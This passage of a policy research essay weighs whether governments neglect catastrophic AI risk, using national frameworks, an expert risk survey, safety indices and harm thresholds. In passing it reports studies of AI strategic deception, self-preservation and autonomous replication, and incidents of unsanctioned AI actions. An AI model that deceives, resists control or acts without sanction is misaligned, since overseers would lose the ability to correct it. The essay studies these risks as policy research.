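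GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article first published by Forbes, makes a broader claim. It argues that governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that operators can't reliably control. The examples need sorting before anyone uses them in a count:

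- **China:** Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. TC260, a Chinese standards body, has a separate tier for advanced systems. The article does not specify which of the four dangers either framework covers.
- **United Arab Emirates:** The framework, which increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds, belongs to the company G42. A researcher shouldn't credit it to the government.
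- **South Korea:** The law identifies high-performance systems by computing power, capability and effect on society. As Schwab and colleagues found, it names neither loss of control nor CBRN weapons, so this is action without a mention.
- **Brazil:** The article lists Brazil among the countries that have passed a law but gives no title or content. Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, which then went to the Chamber of Deputies. A researcher should confirm its current status and read the text before recording either a law or a mention.

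The article also promotes a think tank's proposal for an international agreement on these four dangers, so its author has a reason to emphasise what governments have in common. Even so, it shows how much a count of strategies can miss, since some of these measures may do more to prevent a catastrophe than a paragraph in a strategy would.

### The case that governments are neglecting the risk

The most detailed evidence that governments should be doing more comes from a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025.

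For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks.

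| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The experts also rated "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with most of the risks. If they are right, a government that neither mentions nor acts on catastrophic misuse is ignoring a serious danger it has a duty to address. The difference between the two columns suggests that action would help.

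There are good reasons to treat the probabilities with caution. The survey's definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial losses, and comparable damage to something like democracy. Many of these outcomes would not meet the codebook's definition of catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much stricter definition such as 800 million deaths. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field. The experts may also have had different "practical measures" in mind, since the survey did not specify any.

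The rating of responsibility is also too broad to support an accusation against a particular government. The experts judged all governance actors together, so their answers don't distinguish the US government from Malawi's, or a ministry from a standards committee. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a government could accept every probability in the table and still reasonably decide that its money would save more lives in hospitals.

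*Global Index for AI Safety* concludes that planning for existential risks is "lacking in all countries", and marks government strategy on the subject as absent in all 40. But it doesn't explain how much planning would have been enough. Britain's 2021 strategy included an action on preventing catastrophic risks, so the index must have required more than a mention or considered only newer policy. The finding supports the claim that no government has a full plan for the worst outcomes, but not that governments do nothing about them.

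### Countries that build no frontier models

A low mention rate could be reasonable if most governments have little influence over the dangerous systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the development of advanced models remains concentrated in a few countries, while the number of countries with an AI strategy continues to grow, especially among lower-income economies. The countries now adopting strategies therefore tend to use models built elsewhere. Their governments can't require a foreign company to retrain a model, and a paragraph on catastrophic risk might only take attention away from schools, data protection or electricity supply.

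The AGILE Index, which ranks countries on AI governance, starts from a similar idea. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* that "the level of governance should match the level of development." On this principle, it would be strange to expect the same frontier safety programme from Peru as from the United States. But the principle also requires governance to keep up as AI development advances, and the index says it has not done so in Ireland, Israel and New Zealand.

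The limited evidence on loss of control gives small governments another reason for restraint. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight AI properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for six of the properties "weakly plausible", found conflicting evidence on autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence leaned against situational awareness. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but not to divert resources to it from risks with stronger evidence.

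"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a low probability. The studies cover systems released by mid-2025, so they predate incidents such as the unsanctioned actions the UK AI Security Institute described in July 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that risks with complicated causes can seem less well supported than simpler ones even when they are equally dangerous. If every government waited for the same standard of proof, they would all respond late to loss of control.

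The main objection to excusing countries without frontier developers is that the harm can cross borders. These countries' governments also have some useful options. They can prepare hospitals and power companies for emergencies, require users of AI in critical services to report serious incidents, and test imported models under local conditions. Ireri and colleagues recommend open software, testing in stages and shared results to keep testing costs down.

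A country with no domestic frontier developer may have an excuse for omitting loss of control from its AI strategy. A researcher could test this excuse by checking whether the government has the kind of plan a dependent country would need most, such as one for the failure of an AI system that runs the electricity grid. The silence seems reasonable if such a plan exists, but the lack of a domestic developer explains much less if there is no plan anywhere in government. The excuse doesn't apply to the few governments that could regulate a frontier developer directly, so the researcher should report their mention rate separately.

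### Catastrophic risk and harms closer to home

Some critics would reject the measure. To count catastrophic risk, a researcher must choose a level of harm, and the usual choice gives most weight to dangers that AI safety researchers in rich countries discuss. A government may write at length about disinformation before an election or software that denies people welfare payments and still count as "no mention", which readers can easily mistake for a lack of concern about danger. Iluobe and Selvan's review shows how this could affect African countries, whose governments wrote overwhelmingly about harms from existing systems.

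TechTarget gives this criticism some support in an article on the MIT-led survey. It argues that governments already respond quickly to cybersecurity, misuse and threats to national security, because these risks fit existing institutions and it is clear who is responsible for them, but that they treat fairness, effects on workers and the concentration of power less urgently. Its main example is the US order of June 2026, which followed reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. If that pattern is general, a campaign to raise the mention rate could push governments further towards the risks they already find easiest to act on.

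However, a low rate of mentions of catastrophic risk doesn't mean that governments deal well with local harms. The second Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135 countries on subjects linked to human rights, including public services, inclusion and labour. Many countries with AI strategies and laws still lack the institutions and enforcement needed to protect people, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Governments can fall short on both kinds of harm, and a strategy has room to discuss both.

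If the definition of catastrophic risk included every serious harm, the mention rate would be useless. Nearly every strategy with a chapter on ethics would qualify, and the rate would approach 100% whether or not anyone had thought about engineered pandemics. It is better to code local harms separately and publish their rate beside the one for catastrophic risk. Readers could then see, for example, that a government that wrote nothing about catastrophe had written ten pages on biased algorithms.

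Ireri and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They argue that severe risks from frontier models matter in Africa, but that tests designed in richer countries may miss how those risks would arise there. A model that works safely in a place with reliable power, backup systems and many trained operators may still cause great harm where several essential services depend on one weak network. They therefore propose a threshold for severe harm that depends partly on the size of the economy. The table compares it with other thresholds.

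| Threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP |
| OpenAI's safety framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

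The economic thresholds have very different effects on small countries. In a country with a GDP of $20 billion, a loss of 5% of GDP is $1 billion. If that country lost its entire output for a year, the loss would be only a fifth of the $100 billion that the survey required. The two thresholds are equal for an economy of $2 trillion, which is far larger than any in Africa. A fixed global threshold could therefore exclude a disaster that would ruin a country simply because the country is poor.

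Ireri and colleagues' definition is still narrow in other ways. The danger must be one that would not be so large without frontier AI, and the harm must come fast enough to overwhelm a country's ordinary ability to cope. A gradual loss of jobs or a biased hiring tool would not qualify. They conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose misalignment failures that could happen anywhere than to create new kinds. A codebook could therefore use one definition of loss of control for every country while adjusting the level of economic harm for each.

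In the main example, suppose the adjusted threshold adds four strategies that warn an AI failure could shut down a national payment system. The mention rate would rise from 17% (12 of 70) to 23% (16 of 70). If all four were African, the difference between continents could shrink or disappear. Reporting both rates would show readers how many strategies were counted as silent only because of the original threshold.

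### Comparing the count with other evidence

The AGILE Index scores the AI strategies of 40 countries, but it can't be used to check a mention rate for catastrophic risk. Only four of its 43 indicators concern a strategy's existence or content, and none of those four covers catastrophic risk. Zeng and colleagues gave each country either 0 or 100 for having a strategy, for including a workable plan, for covering training and for covering ethics. A strategy with clear targets, a training scheme and a chapter on biased algorithms would get full marks without discussing any catastrophe. All 40 countries got 100 for having a strategy, so that indicator can't explain any difference in what they wrote.

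Disagreement between the AGILE Index and the mention rate would therefore show mainly that they measure different things. The United States, for example, fell from first to second place among the countries in the previous edition, mainly because the government had become more lenient on AI legislation and had revoked Biden's executive order. Yet a few months after the index's data were collected, the same government named biological and nuclear weapons in its action plan, which would count as a mention even though the country's governance score had fallen.

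Agreement between mentions of catastrophic risk and index scores could also mislead. Countries with a higher GDP per person tend to score higher on the AGILE Index. If they also mention catastrophic risk more often, the two measures will rise together even if income is their only connection. A researcher would have to compare countries of similar income before treating the agreement as support. The AGILE Index and *Global Index for AI Safety* also come from the same group of researchers in Beijing and share some methods, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

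*Global Index for AI Safety* is a better comparison because it separates institutions from planning for existential risk. The United States ranked first with 76 points out of 100, even though the index found no government strategy for existential risks there or in any other country. A country can therefore score well on AI safety overall and still have a gap in the one area that a mention rate is meant to measure. If a full count found passages on catastrophic risk in many of the 40 strategies, that result and the index together would suggest that governments name the danger but do not plan for it. If it found very few, the evidence of neglect would be stronger, at least for governments with no relevant institution or law.

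The expert survey gives results by risk, so it can't be compared country by country, but it can help to show which risks governments cover less than experts would expect. The experts gave misalignment and the centralisation of power similar chances of catastrophe, about 17% and 18%. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, 11 provisions on risk assessment covered loss of control and only five covered the concentration of power. The categories don't match exactly, and the provisions are mostly from laws and guidance, but on these figures governments seem more likely to be neglecting the concentration of power than loss of control. A codebook limited to misuse, loss of control and mass deaths might not record the concentration of power at all.

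If experts' concerns closely match governments' texts, the two groups may share a debate rather than have reached the same conclusion independently. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, where officials read many of the same reports as the experts and attend the same meetings. A mismatch in Africa or Latin America could mean that governments there have overlooked a danger, or that the survey included too few people who know the local dangers.
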